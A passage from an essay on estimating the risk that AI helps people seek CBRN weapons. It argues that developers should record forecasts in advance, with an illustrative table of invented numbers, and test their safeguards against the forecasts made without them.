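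A model can also help researchers decide what to study. The high end of GovAI's range for how many capable PhDs would try is 100 times the low end, while a laboratory trial might show that AI doubles or triples the number of people who can do the work. Narrowing GovAI's range would probably improve the estimate of risk more than another trial would, although companies and institutes have put most of their effort into trials.

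Finally, analysts can update a model when evidence arrives, although years without an attack may change it only slowly. In an illustration by Booker and colleagues, accounting for the absence of attacks lowers the average forecast probability of a nuclear attack within ten years from 29.2 to 23.2 per cent.

These are good arguments for building models, but they don't justify believing the results. JASON accepted that models can help experts think even if they can't predict, and proposed judging such models by whether experts make better decisions with them. It also warned against building models too early and neglecting to collect data. The history of Lugar's survey shows another danger, which is that people can quote a number without its caveats. A company can reasonably use an untested model to decide what to study or which safeguards to prepare, but it should not present the model's estimate,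 such as a risk of 0.6 per cent a year from its product, as a measurement.

### What a developer could record in advance

A developer could make its model much easier to test by writing down what it expects before the evidence comes in. Zhang recommends doing this for the skills and resources of the attackers that a laboratory trial is meant to represent. The same approach would work for motives if the developer forecasts events common enough to count. All the numbers in this table are invented.

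| Assumption | Forecast for the next two years | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| The motive categories are clear | Independent coders reach a kappa of at least 0.7 for every motive | A lower kappa for any motive |
| Few people who ask about these weapons want to use them | Between 1 and 5 per cent of users banned for such questions also state a wish to kill | A share outside that range |
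| News of a dangerous model prompts attempts | Requests that include a stated wish to kill at least double, per million users, in the month after a widely reported warning | No increase, or one just as large among plainly curious users |
| Most seekers act alone | At least two thirds of people charged with seeking a CBRN weapon had no accomplice | Fewer than half |
| AI draws in novices | The share of those charged who have no scientific training rises by half | No rise |

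Forecasts like these can separate rival models quickly. Suppose one model implies two new court cases a year worldwide in which somebody took material steps towards a CBRN weapon with help from AI, and another implies ten. If cases arise independently, three in the first year would be about 24 times as likely under the first model as under the second. One year of arrests would be far more informative than the 50 quiet years that favoured one estimate over another by only 1.5 to 1. But arrests also depend on how hard the police look, so the developer should say beforehand how it will allow for that.

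The record should include dates, definitions and the name of the person who will judge the results, preferably someone outside the company. Rival experts could negotiate it, as *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* proposes for clashing schools of thought, so that neither side can later call the test unfair. If the developer changes a definition, it should keep the old one and score the results under both. The argument over whether Anthropic clarified or revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026 would matter less if outsiders could see how each version would have classified the same model.

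A company may want to keep some of this information private, such as how many dangerous users it finds or what its reviewers look for. It could deposit the full record with a government institute, publish the general assumptions immediately and release the scores later. None of the forecasts in the table includes information on how to make a weapon.

The developer should also forecast what will happen with and without its safeguards. Otherwise it could credit its safeguards for a quiet period, just as the 2008 commission could have credited its warning. The forecast without safeguards is hard to check, but the developer could introduce a safeguard at different times in similar countries and compare the results. For example, it might expect a new reporting policy to halve the number of people who ask for help with a weapon and say they want to kill. If that number falls no faster where the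 policy applies, the developer should admit that it was wrong about what deters them.
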